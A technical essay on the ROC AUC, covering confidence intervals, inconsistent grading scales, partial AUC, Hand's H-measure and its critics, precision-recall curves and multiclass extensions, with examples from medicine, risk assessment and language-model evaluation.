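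DeLong's method is most useful for comparing two scores on the same patients. Patients who are hard for one model to rank are often hard for the other, so the errors in the two AUCs partly cancel when you subtract one from the other. The method accounts for this by estimating how strongly the errors are related. He et al. criticise a cancer study that declared a model with an AUC of 0.95 better than models with 0.92 and 0.87 without such a test. If each score is measured on separate patients, the errors do not cancel and the samples have to be large. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90 takes 176 positives and 176 negatives for each score. Comparing AUCs between two groups of people also requires large samples, because the groups contain different people.

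The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by resampling the data instead of using the formula. You draw a new sample of positives from the observed positives, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. You do the same for the negatives, compute the AUC, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting AUCs is an approximate 95% confidence interval, which can be lopsided and never goes above 1. If some patients contributed several scans, you can draw patients instead of scans to keep related scans together.

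The bootstrap can't make up for data the sample lacks, though. If every positive in the sample outscores every negative, the same is true in every bootstrap sample, and the interval shrinks to the single value 1. DeLong's standard error is also zero in this case, but neither result means that the score is perfect.

### Grades such as "acceptable" and "excellent"

Many reports grade the AUC in words, but their grades conflict. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues collected grades from evaluations of risk assessments used by governments, and found that they sometimes differ even within criminal justice. Mathematica, a research organisation, treats 0.70 or higher as "a strong model fit" in a report prepared for an arm of the US Department of Education. HireVue, a company that sells hiring assessments, considers anything above 0.60 enough to distinguish two classes "fairly well".

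Medical papers also label the same AUC inconsistently. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, quote one scale on which an AUC of 0.65 is "acceptable" and another on which it is "poor". An AUC of 0.85 is "excellent" on one of the scales they quote and "good" on two others. In geology, *Logging-data-driven lithology identification of conglomerate reservoir*, which uses machine learning to identify rock types, would class 0.85 as moderate.

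White and colleagues say that these cut-offs have "no scientific basis" and present evidence that they do harm. They extracted 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers. The distribution should be smooth if researchers simply reported what they found, but it had too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below. White and colleagues suspect that some researchers get their AUC past a cut-off by reanalysing their data, or by trying many models and reporting the best. The pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results, so selection by journals is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An ordinary confidence interval does not account for selective reanalysis or reporting.

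Baker and colleagues defend the AUC against most of Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' criticisms, but they too reject a universal standard of "good enough". They checked the 2005 paper by Rice and Harris that the Mathematica report cites to support its grade, and found no such cut-off in it.

Sampling error makes the grades even less meaningful. With 20 positives, 80 negatives and an AUC of 0.75, the 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.88. On one of the scales White and colleagues quote, that range covers "poor", "fair" and "good". The AUC, its interval and the number of cases in each class are more informative than any of these words. Whether 0.75 is high enough depends on the decision and on how well the score performs at the thresholds people would use.

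## What an average over all thresholds leaves out

The AUC is an average over thresholds, though people often call it "threshold-free". The ROC plot is one unit wide, so the area under the curve equals the curve's average height, which is the mean TPR when every FPR from 0 to 1 counts equally. A score with an AUC of 0.75 catches 75% of positives on average across those FPRs, but it may catch many more or many fewer at the FPR a particular user can tolerate.

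Most of those FPRs are irrelevant to most decisions. Half of the weight in the average falls on thresholds that flag more than half of all negatives. If only 1% of cases are positive, an FPR of 10% already produces about ten false alarms for every positive, yet nine tenths of the weight falls on higher FPRs. The AUC weights all FPRs equally, so a stretch of the score scale where few negatives lie adds little to the average, however wide it is. Baker and colleagues' description of the AUC as considering all thresholds equally is therefore not strictly accurate.

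### Two curves with the same area

Consider two invented scores for the same decision.

- Under score A, half the positives score above every negative, and the other half score just like the negatives. The ROC curve rises from (0,0) to (0, 0.5) and then runs straight to (1,1).
- Under score B, half the negatives score below every positive, and the other half score just like the positives. The curve runs straight from (0,0) to (0.5, 1) and then along the top edge to (1,1).

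Either way, half of the positive–negative pairs are certain to be in the right order and the rest are a coin toss, so both AUCs are 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The TPRs are very different:

| FPR | TPR of score A | TPR of score B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 10% |
| 0.33 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 100% |

A fraud investigator who can bother at most 5% of honest customers should use A, which catches five times as many frauds as B. A doctor who wants to rule out a dangerous disease and can send half of the healthy patients for a second test should use B, which misses no one who has it.

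Curves that cross like this are common. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that researchers often improve a model in small steps, so they compare similar models, whose curves usually cross. He cites a comparison by Provost and colleagues in which a single classifier was best at every point of the curve on only one of ten data sets. The score with the larger AUC is the better choice at any FPR if its curve lies wholly above the other, but if the curves cross, it may be worse over almost the whole range of FPRs that anyone would use.

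### Measuring only the part of the curve in use

If you know roughly which FPRs are tolerable, you can average the TPR over only those. The partial AUC is the area under that part of the curve. Between FPRs of 0 and 0.1, it is 0.0525 for score A and 0.01 for score B. Dividing by the width of the range gives mean TPRs of 52.5% and 10%, compared with 5% for a useless score. Some software instead rescales the partial area so that it is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. On that scale, it is 0.75 for A and 0.53 for B, so a partial AUC means little without its range and scaling.

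A simpler option is to report the TPR at one fixed FPR, such as 1%, but Baker and colleagues think the partial AUC can be useful even when only one threshold matters. New data will differ from the test data, so a model that works well across neighbouring thresholds is a safer choice than one known to work at a single threshold. Several thresholds may also matter when the score only advises the person who makes the decision.

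Research on language models now often reports the TPR at a low FPR beside the AUC. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested models as detectors of unsafe text and of answers that their source documents do not support. Each model classified a text either directly or after writing out its reasoning, and the score was the probability it gave to the "unsafe" or "unsupported" label. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, the weighted averages over nine sets of safe and unsafe text were:

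| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 24% | 36% |
| TPR at 3% FPR | 45% | 54% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 58% | 63% |
| TPR at 15% FPR | 78% | 78% |

The AUCs are practically equal, but a service that can block at most 1% of harmless messages would catch about 50% more unsafe ones with the reasoning turned off. Chegini and colleagues trace the difference to overconfidence. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 and 1, even for texts the model got wrong. In one example, the model's probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Once some harmless texts score that high, only a threshold near the top keeps the FPR at 1%, and that threshold misses many unsafe texts.

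The pattern has exceptions. On a set of questions about Covid, a different model caught 71% of the unsupported answers at a 1% FPR with reasoning and 27% without. The AUC was not reliably higher with reasoning either. Of the five general-purpose models tested on unsafe text, only two had a higher AUC with reasoning, and by no more than 0.003.

Another example is membership inference, which means working out whether a given item was in a model's training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, attacked a small language model after each of ten passes through its training data. The attack's AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797, but at very low FPRs the attack seemed to identify fewer training texts after the later passes than after the earlier ones. Whether more training made the model leak more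 therefore depends on how low an FPR the attacker needs.

A score with a high AUC can have a high or low TPR at low FPRs. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an attack with a mean AUC of 0.878. Across six kinds of text, the attack identified between 15% and 40% of the training texts at a 1% FPR, and between 4% and 18% at 0.1%. If the two classes' scores followed bell curves of equal spread, an AUC of 0.878 would give TPRs of about 25% and 7%.

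Estimating these low-FPR figures takes many negatives. With 80 negatives, each false positive adds 1.25 percentage points to the FPR, so keeping it at or below 1% allows no false positives. With 1,000 negatives, the ten highest-scoring ones determine the threshold for a 1% FPR. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), which re-examines the attack that Hayes and colleagues used, found that the items it flags at extremely low FPRs vary considerably from run to run, while the overall ranking remains informative. The TPR at a low FPR is therefore less stable than the AUC, though it is often more relevant.

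### Hand's objection: each score gets its own costs

Hand regards crossing curves as a well-known and lesser problem. He mainly objects that the AUC is "incoherent" as a measure of decisions, because the relative weight it gives false positives and false negatives depends on the score being evaluated.

His argument starts from the link between thresholds and harms. For a calibrated score, a threshold of 1/3 is best when a missed positive is twice as bad as a false alarm, and 2/3 is best when a false alarm is twice as bad. Often nobody knows the ratio in advance. A reasonable response is to decide how much weight each possible ratio deserves, work out the harm at the best threshold for each, and take the weighted average. Hand proves that the AUC corresponds to an average of this kind:

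average minimum harm = 2b(1 − b)(1 − AUC),

where b is the base rate and the costs of the two errors always add up to 1. (If the ROC curve has dents, the formula applies to the area after straight lines have bridged them.) But the formula holds only for one particular set of weights. The weight on each threshold has to equal the share of cases to which the score, once calibrated, assigns exactly that risk. These shares differ from score to score, so the weights do too.

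Suppose we apply scores A and B to 100 positives and 100 negatives. Under A, 50 of the positives have a risk of 100%, and the other 150 cases have a risk of 1/3. Under B, 50 of the negatives have a risk of 0, and the other 150 cases have a risk of 2/3. So three quarters of the weight falls on a threshold of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. The table gives the harm at the best threshold, counting the less serious error as 1 and the more serious as 2.

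| | Harm with score A | Harm with score B |
|---|---|---|
| A missed positive is twice as bad (threshold 1/3) | 100 | 50 |
| A false alarm is twice as bad (threshold 2/3) | 50 | 100 |

The AUC thus gives the most weight to the first row for A and the second row for B, which is the row where each model does worse. The remaining quarter of the weight falls on extremes where one kind of error counts as harmless and the total harm is zero. This is a poor way to compare models, because the harm of missing a tumour doesn't depend on which model the hospital bought.

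Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every score. Ideally these come from people who know the problem. As a default he proposes a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, which gives a threshold t the weight 6t(1 − t). The weight is highest at 1/2, where the two errors are equally bad, and falls to zero at either end. With L for the weighted average harm at the best thresholds and L_max for the same average with a useless score,

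H = 1 − L/L_max,

so H is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

AUC and H can rank two models in opposite orders. Hand fitted two models to a small set of data on bank customers, using different information about the customers for each. The first had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, and the second had an AUC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. Both models are nearly useless and the differences are tiny, so the example doesn't show that H gives the better ranking.

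Unlike the AUC, H depends on the base rate. When half of all cases are positive, A and B both have an H of 0.35. At a base rate of 10%, A's H is 0.49 and B's is 0.04. B's H is so low because B assigns nobody a risk above 18% at that base rate. At any higher threshold, the best way to use B is to flag nobody, and H's default weighting puts 91% of the weight on those thresholds.

This makes the default risky for medical screening, where missing a case is usually much worse than a false alarm. For ovarian tumours, the lowest threshold that clinicians gave Van Calster and colleagues was 5%, which makes one missed positive as bad as 19 false alarms. At that ratio, among 1,000 patients with a base rate of 10%, the best use of B would do as much harm as 450 false alarms, and the best use of A as much as 900. The default gives only 2.8% of its weight to thresholds below 10%, where B is the better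 score. Hand does say that anyone who knows more about how harmful each error is should choose other weights, and also report the default so that others can compare.

### Whether the AUC is incoherent after all

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's mathematics, which averages the harm over cost ratios, but reject his assumption that people use the best threshold for each ratio. They argue that people may not know how to find the best threshold in practice, and that the best one on the test data may not be the best on new data.

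They therefore separate the threshold from the costs. Pick a case at random and use its score as the threshold. Independently, pick the relative cost of the two errors at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the two classes count equally, the expected loss is

(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4.

The loss is 1/4 for a perfect score, 1/2 for a useless one and 3/4 for a perfectly reversed one. Even a perfect score has some loss, because the threshold is usually in the wrong place. The AUC is coherent in the sense that the procedure is the same for every score.

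Flach and colleagues also show that H closely resembles an older measure, the area under the cost curve, which plots the lowest achievable loss against the relative importance of the two errors. Unlike the older measure, H depends on the base rate and uses the beta distribution instead of equal weights. They find neither change better justified than the original, and Hand himself calls his choice of parameters arbitrary.

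Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) replied to Flach and colleagues in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, first restating the objection to the AUC without misclassification costs. Suppose a user will flag everyone whose risk exceeds a threshold that has not yet been chosen. The expected share of correct decisions is a simple function of the AUC if the user's chance of choosing each threshold matches the distribution of the score's risks. That distribution can differ between models, but it would be odd to expect a user to choose a threshold of 90% with one model and not with another.

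Hand and Anagnostopoulos concede that the AUC is coherent for a different kind of decision. A fraud team may have the staff to examine a fixed share of transactions, whatever their risks. Each model reaches that share at a different risk, so the threshold has to differ between models. Averaging over possible shares treats every model alike. But using the AUC amounts to assuming that all shares are equally likely, from almost no transactions to almost all of them, which they consider inappropriate for nearly any real use.

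The two sides' results are mathematically consistent. With classes of equal size, the expected share of correct decisions in Hand and Anagnostopoulos's paper is 1/4 + AUC/2, which is 1 minus the expected loss in Flach and colleagues' paper. The two sides disagree about what should stay the same when someone compares two scores. Hand holds the costs constant because they belong to the problem, while Flach and colleagues hold constant the way of picking a threshold. Hand acknowledges that no measure can generally do both.

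Hand is more convincing about decisions. People do misplace thresholds, but almost nobody sets them without regard to costs. His criticism doesn't affect the AUC's meaning as a ranking probability, however. As Flach and colleagues point out, the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative means the same thing for every score. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later proposed the more practical approach of finding out how the user will choose the threshold and comparing the models' expected losses under that method.

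### Stated risks and correct alarms

Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the AUC unchanged, as with the ADNEX probabilities divided by 100. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues illustrate this by halving every score. If the original scores were calibrated, a person with a halved score of 30% has a true risk of 60%. A doctor who uses the halved scores and treats everyone with a stated risk of 10% or more would leave untreated all the patients whose true risk is between 10% and 20%. In the ten-case example, halving would lower the highest score to 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag nobody, but the AUC would still be 0.854.

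*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* proves the general result. If f is a strictly increasing function, a case reaches the threshold t on the old scale exactly when it reaches f(t) on the new one. Corresponding thresholds therefore flag the same people, and the TPR and FPR do not change. So recalibrating a score can correct its stated risks but cannot improve its ranking. The exception is a method that merges neighbouring scores, which creates ties. Giving the positive at 0.6 and the negative at 0.7 the same score would turn one wrongly ordered pair into a tie and raise the AUC from 0.854 to 0.875.

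Baker and colleagues answer that accuracy does not measure calibration either, and that anyone who cares about stated risks should add a measure designed for them. That is good advice, although accuracy at a fixed threshold does at least fall when the ten scores are halved, from 70% to 60% at a threshold of 0.5.

The AUC also gives no indication of how often an alarm is correct. Suppose the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal spread and the AUC is 0.70. With the threshold halfway between the two means, the TPR is about 0.64 and the FPR about 0.36. The PPV then depends on the base rate (calculated here from the unrounded rates):

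| Base rate | PPV at this threshold | PPV given in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | about 70% |
| 10% | 17% | about 25% |
| 3% | 5% | about 10% |

The last column comes from an illustration of the same point, also for an AUC of about 0.70. Its values are higher because they imply stricter thresholds, with a different one in each row. The likelihood ratio (the TPR divided by the FPR) is 1.8 at the halfway threshold, but the PPVs in the last column require ratios of about 2.3, 3 and 3.6. On the bell-curve model, a threshold with a ratio of 3.6 misses about four fifths of the positives. The column therefore understates how far the PPV falls when the base rate drops and the threshold stays the same.

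*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* is mainly about violent offences by people awaiting trial, and it gives base rates of 2% to 5% for them. At a base rate of 3%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 for half of its flags to be correct, and the paper gives a range of 2 to 6 for existing tools. If the AUC is 0.70 and scores follow bell curves, a threshold that reaches a ratio of 32 would catch about 2 in every 100,000 positives. Real scores may not follow bell curves that far into the tails, but most of the people a tool with this AUC flags for a rare outcome will still be false alarms, even though it can help to sort people into higher and lower risk.

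The same problem affects membership inference. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, the researchers tested the attack against models trained to avoid overfitting, set thresholds without access to the target's own data, and assumed that few candidate items had been in the training data. Under these conditions, the attack's positive predictive value (PPV) fell from nearly perfect to much lower levels.

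### Precision–recall curves for rare positives

Because of this, some researchers prefer the precision–recall curve when positives are rare. It plots precision (the PPV) against recall (the TPR), and the area under it (AUPRC) is precision averaged evenly over every recall from 0 to 1. Chegini and colleagues cite earlier work describing ROC curves as deceptively optimistic when negatives greatly outnumber positives. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for individual made-up words in a model's answer, reports both areas but treats the AUPRC as more informative because most words in an answer are sound. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a comparison of 16 detectors of made-up answers, instead uses the AUC as its main measure.

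A precision–recall curve contains no information beyond the ROC curve and the base rate. The formula for the PPV converts any point on one into a point on the other. Moreover, if one score has a lower FPR than another at every TPR, it also has a higher precision at every recall. The two areas can therefore disagree only about scores whose curves cross, as those of A and B do. At a base rate of 10%:

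| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 50% recall | 100% | 18% |
| Precision at 75% recall | 14% | 18% |
| Precision at 100% recall | 10% | 18% |
| AUPRC | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The AUPRC is much higher for A than for B even when the classes are equal in size (0.82 against 0.67), so it does more than adjust for rare positives. It gives extra weight to whether the very highest scores belong to positives. That suits a fraud team that will look only at the most suspicious transactions, but not a screening programme that has to find nearly every case, for which B is the better score at any base rate. Like the AUC, the AUPRC is an average over thresholds, so it may not reflect performance at the threshold that matters.

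The AUPRC is also harder to interpret, because a useless score has an AUPRC equal to the base rate. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested ways of detecting made-up answers from models that interpret medical images. One detector, RadFlag, had an AUPRC of 0.73 on a model whose answers were made up 76.5% of the time. Random scores would have had a higher AUPRC, about 0.77, and RadFlag's AUC was 0.37. On another model, with a base rate of 44%, RadFlag's AUPRC was lower, at 0.39, although its AUC was higher, at 0.45. It is fair to compare the AUPRCs of detectors on the same data set, because the base rate is the same for all of them. Across data sets, a difference in AUPRC may reflect only a difference in base rates.

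When positives are rare, ROC curves can mislead readers, who may see a curve that passes close to the top left corner and assume that most alarms will be correct. The criticism that the curves are deceptive is fair only in this sense, because the TPRs and FPRs they show are accurate, and anyone who knows the base rate can use them to calculate the precision.

### Is the AUC worse than other single numbers?

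Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues combine several of these criticisms into a general case against how public agencies use the AUC. An agency typically picks the score with the highest AUC and then sets the thresholds, by which time the choice of score looks like a settled technical matter. But any threshold implies a judgement about how bad each of the two errors is, and the researchers argue that policymakers should make that judgement openly. For instance, officials have repeatedly changed the thresholds of PATTERN, a risk score for US federal prisoners, while its AUC remained a main argument for using it.

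The full ROC curve would help with that judgement. The best threshold is at the point where the slope of the curve equals

(number of negatives × cost of a false alarm) / (number of positives × cost of a missed positive).

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues print this formula with the numbers of positives and negatives swapped, which changes the result unless the classes are equal in size. But they are right that the area alone does not determine the slope at any point on the curve, so the area cannot be used to choose a threshold or predict the consequences of using it.

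Baker and colleagues agree that these are serious problems but deny that the AUC causes them. They argue that people misuse every measure. Accuracy, which Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use as their standard of comparison, treats a missed positive and a false alarm as equally bad. No measure of predictive performance can show that teachers had no training in using a model's warnings, or that the help offered to students did not work. They also argue that choosing one model from many requires a single number to sort them by, because several measures, or whole curves, will usually point to different models as best. People who sort by one number can still look at others. The Mathematica report, which Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues criticise for relying on the AUC, came from a team that had considered nine measures in a more technical paper.

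This defence works for many of the charges, but not for the complaint about thresholds, because a measure taken at the threshold people will use does not average in thresholds they would never use. Baker and colleagues partly concede this when they say that such a measure is the more natural choice if the threshold is known. The need for a single number doesn't favour the AUC either. The total harm at an agreed threshold and cost ratio is also a single number, and it differs between scores A and B, which have the same AUC. Agreeing on the costs is difficult, but Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues want agencies to have that discussion.

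The AUC is easier to defend when the threshold is not yet known. A researcher looking for promising blood markers, or a company whose software will go to hospitals with different priorities, may reasonably want to know first whether a score ranks people well.

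## Extending the AUC to more than two classes

The ROC curve has no direct equivalent for models that choose among more than two classes, such as the possible diseases of a plant. With two classes, there is one threshold and two kinds of error, so each threshold can be drawn as a point on a flat plot. With three classes, A, B and C, the model gives each case three probabilities that add up to 1. A rule for turning these probabilities into decisions has two adjustable numbers instead of one, and it can make six kinds of error, such as calling an A a B or an A a C. A plot of all six error rates would need six axes.

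Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, conclude that the area has no obvious extension to several classes. The ranking probability does extend to them, because you can always compare two cases at a time. The common methods differ in which pairs they compare and how they average the results.

### One class against all the others

The one-versus-all method splits the problem into several two-class problems. Here are a model's probabilities for eight invented cases:

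| Case | True class | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | A | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 4 | A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 5 | B | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 6 | B | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 7 | C | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 8 | C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

1. Treat class A as positive and pool B and C as negative.
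2. Use the probability of A as the score and ignore the other two columns. The four positives score 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, and the four negatives score 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.
3. Count pairs as usual. Only one of the 16 is in the wrong order (0.40 against 0.50), so the AUC for A is 15/16, or 0.938.
4. Repeat for B with the second column. Case 5 outscores all six negatives and case 6 outscores three of them, so the AUC for B is 9/12, or 0.75.
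5. Repeat for C with the third column. Both positives outscore every negative, so the AUC for C is 1.

Software usually calls this "one-versus-rest". *GANet* (2026), which presents a small model for identifying plant diseases, uses it for 38 classes and averages the 38 curves. There are three usual ways to average:

| Average | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mean ("macro") | (0.938 + 0.75 + 1)/3 | 0.896 | Ranking ability for a class picked at random, however rare |
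| Mean weighted by class size | (4 × 0.938 + 2 × 0.75 + 2 × 1)/8 | 0.906 | Ranking ability for the class of a case picked at random |
| Pooled ("micro") | 118/128 | 0.922 | The chance that a random probability for a true class exceeds a random probability for a wrong class |

The pooled version treats the table as one list of 24 probabilities, 8 for the case's true class and 16 for a wrong class. Pairing each of the 8 with each of the 16 gives 128 pairs, of which 118 are in the right order. Many of these pairs compare different columns, such as case 6's probability of B with case 4's probability of C. The result therefore depends on whether the probabilities for different classes are on a common scale, as well as on the order within each column.

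This gives the pooled version a serious flaw when classes are unequal in size. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases are A, 50 are B and 50 are C, and a model simply gives every case the class frequencies as its probabilities, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Each one-versus-all AUC is 0.5, because all cases have the same probability for a given class. But the pooled AUC is 0.925, because 90% of the true-class probabilities are 0.90, while 95% of the wrong-class probabilities are 0.05.

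The scikit-learn example page *Multiclass Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC)* recommends the pooled version over the simple mean for highly imbalanced classes. That is bad advice for measuring ranking ability, and the page later warns that the majority class can dominate the result.

The area under an average ROC curve depends on how the curves are averaged. The page's code averages the classes' TPRs at each FPR, so the area under the resulting curve is the mean of the classes' AUCs. The formulas above the code suggest averaging both rates at each threshold, which mixes the columns again and generally gives a different area.

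scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score* has no default method for more than two classes. It raises an error until the user chooses `'ovr'` (one-versus-rest) or `'ovo'` (one-versus-one, which compares classes in pairs). It then returns the simple mean of the AUCs by default, though with `'ovr'`, setting `average=None` returns the AUC for each class. The current version dates from June (*Version 1.9*, 2026), and the development notes for the next version, dated November, list no change to this behaviour. The score columns must follow the order of the class labels, which is numerical or alphabetical unless the user specifies another. Columns in the wrong order can produce a very low AUC for a good model.

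### The result depends on the mix of the other classes

Multiplying all the negatives in a two-class problem leaves the AUC unchanged. With three classes, however, the negatives are a mixture, and a change in the mixture changes the AUC. A random negative for class A is a B with probability q, where q is B's share of all the cases that are not A, and otherwise it is a C. So

AUC of A against the rest = q × (AUC of A against B) + (1 − q) × (AUC of A against C),

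where all three AUCs use the probability of A as the score.

Suppose a model separates A from B with an AUC of 0.95, but A from C with an AUC of only 0.55. In a hospital where B makes up 90% of the patients outside A and C makes up the other 10%, the one-versus-all AUC for A is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.91. In a hospital where those two shares are swapped, it is 0.59, even though the model and the scores it gives to patients of each class are the same.

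In the eight-case example, the AUC for B also depends on the mix of A and C cases. It is 0.875 against the four A cases and 0.5 against the two C cases, which gives 0.75 overall. If there were twice as many C cases as A cases and these two AUCs stayed the same, the overall AUC would be 0.625.

The simple mean of one-versus-all AUCs still depends on how common each class is. Each class counts equally as the positive class, but common classes count for more among the negatives, as the scikit-learn documentation points out. *Why Bonds Fail Differently?* (2025), which predicts types of bond default, calls the simple mean especially suitable for imbalanced classes because each class counts equally, but this is true only of the positive classes.

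Giudici, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiclass ROC Curve*, object instead that comparing one class with all the others creates severe imbalance and may bias the curve. Imbalance alone does not raise or lower the AUC, though it makes the AUC imprecise when positives are few. The AUC does change with the mix of classes among the negatives.

This dependence is sometimes useful. If a clinic needs to know whether patients have disease A or something else, the other diseases should count in proportion to how often the clinic sees them. The resulting AUC applies to that clinic, and another clinic has to recalculate it for its own patients.

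### Hand and Till's pairwise measure

Hand and Till avoid pooling classes by comparing them two at a time. For two classes i and j, they define A(i|j) as the chance that a random member of i has a higher estimated probability of belonging to i than a random member of j. This is an ordinary AUC with i as the positive class, j as the negative class and all other classes left out.

With two classes, A(i|j) and A(j|i) are equal, because a case with a high probability of one class must have a low probability of the other. With three classes, some of the probability can go to the third, so the two numbers can differ. Case 6 is a B, but half of its probability went to A. Its probability of B, 0.28, is lower than either C case's probability of B, so A(B|C) is 2/4. But both B cases have lower probabilities of C than both C cases do, so A(C|B) is 1.

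The labels are arbitrary, so there is no reason to prefer one direction. Hand and Till take the mean of the two, A(i,j), and then average over all pairs of classes. With c classes,

M = 2/(c(c − 1)) × the sum of A(i,j) over all pairs i < j.

| Pair | Using the first class's probability | Using the second class's probability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
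| B and C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

M is the mean of the last column, 0.875. It does not depend on the class sizes, provided the scores within each class keep the same distribution. In scikit-learn, `'ovo'` with the simple mean computes M. Computing M requires only the probabilities from a single model, which the code on the example page reuses for every pair of classes. The page's text describes one-versus-one as fitting a separate classifier for each pair, which is a way of training models.

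M weights all classes equally, so chance results in a very small class can noticeably change the average. Giudici and colleagues used blood samples from 16,188 people to tell 19 diagnoses apart. The rarest diagnosis made up 0.1% of the data, or roughly 16 samples, but it counts as much in M as the healthy class, which made up 35%. The pairwise AUCs also share cases, which makes it difficult to derive a formula for the standard error, so Hand and Till recommend the bootstrap.

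M is hard to compare between problems with different numbers of classes. Hand and Till work out an example in which the classes' scores follow bell curves of equal spread, lined up at equal distances along one scale. If neighbouring means are one standard deviation apart and the classes are equally common, their formulas give:

| Number of classes | M | Best possible share of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
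| 2 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 51% |

Neighbouring classes are no easier to tell apart with five classes than with two. With five, M is higher because more of the pairs are far apart, but the share of correct decisions is lower because the middle classes have neighbours on both sides. A useless model has an M of 0.5 for any number of classes, but its accuracy falls to 1/c with c equally common classes.

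The best model by M can also differ from the best by accuracy. Hand and Till tested three kinds of model on eight data sets, and the two measures ranked the models differently on four of them. On a set of car evaluations, logistic regression came last by M and first by accuracy.

### A high average can hide a complete failure

Suppose a model for 38 equally common plant diseases separates every pair perfectly except one, which it separates no better than chance. That pair has an AUC of 0.5 and the other 702 have an AUC of 1, so M is 0.9993, as is the simple mean of the one-versus-all AUCs. Even the two confused diseases have one-versus-all AUCs of 0.986, because the negatives for each include 36 other diseases that the model separates from it perfectly. A farmer who saw only M and the one-versus-all AUCs would not notice the confusion, which matters if the two diseases need different treatments.

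With three classes, a summary AUC can also hide differences between pairs. The scikit-learn page uses measurements of three species of iris, with a lot of random noise added to make the task harder. The mean AUC is 0.78 by either method, but the AUC is only 0.64 for telling *virginica* from *versicolor* and 0.90 for telling *virginica* from *setosa*. The one-versus-all AUC for *virginica* is 0.77, which doesn't reveal this difference.

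A low one-versus-all AUC is just as ambiguous. *MF-GCN* (2025), which sorts people into three classes of depression from their eye movements, faces and voices, reports the lowest AUCs for class 1 and concludes that this class overlaps with both of the others. That may be true, but class 1 could also overlap with only one of them. If the other two classes are equally common, an AUC of 0.80 could come from pairwise AUCs of 0.80 and 0.80 or of 1 and 0.60, and telling these cases apart requires the pairwise AUCs.

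Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, constructed a three-class example with 800, 150 and 50 cases and scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 was 0.444 for the smallest class, but the average over all three classes was 0.707 when they counted equally and 0.888 when they were weighted by size. They conclude that readers can't interpret an F1 value for several classes without knowing the averaging rule. The same applies to an AUC for several classes.

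It is better to report the AUC for each pair of classes, or at least the lowest few when there are hundreds of pairs, along with the number of cases in each class. If you need a single number to compare models, M, the average AUC over all pairs, is a better choice than a one-versus-all average unless the test data have the class proportions you care about.

### The highest probability may belong to the wrong class

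Most models with several classes assign each case to the class with the highest probability. Good AUCs do not guarantee that this is the right class. Suppose a model gives every member of a class the same probabilities:

| True class | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In each column, the correct class has the highest value, so all three one-versus-all AUCs are 1, and so is M. But A has the highest probability in every row, so the model assigns everyone to A. If the classes are equally common, two thirds of its decisions are wrong.

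An AUC compares different cases within one column, but choosing a class means comparing the columns for a single case. The equivalent problem with two classes is a badly placed threshold, which has a similar solution. Here, subtracting 0.5 from the first column, 0.3 from the second and 0.1 from the third before choosing the highest value would make every decision correct. Adjustments like these should come from separate data, not the test cases.

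The eight cases contain a milder example. The AUC for C is 1, but case 7, which is a C, has a higher probability of B than of C, so the model misclassifies it. The model also misclassifies case 6. A table of true classes against assigned classes (a confusion matrix) shows such errors, so it belongs beside the AUCs whenever the assigned classes will be used as decisions.

### The volume under the surface and AUC-mu

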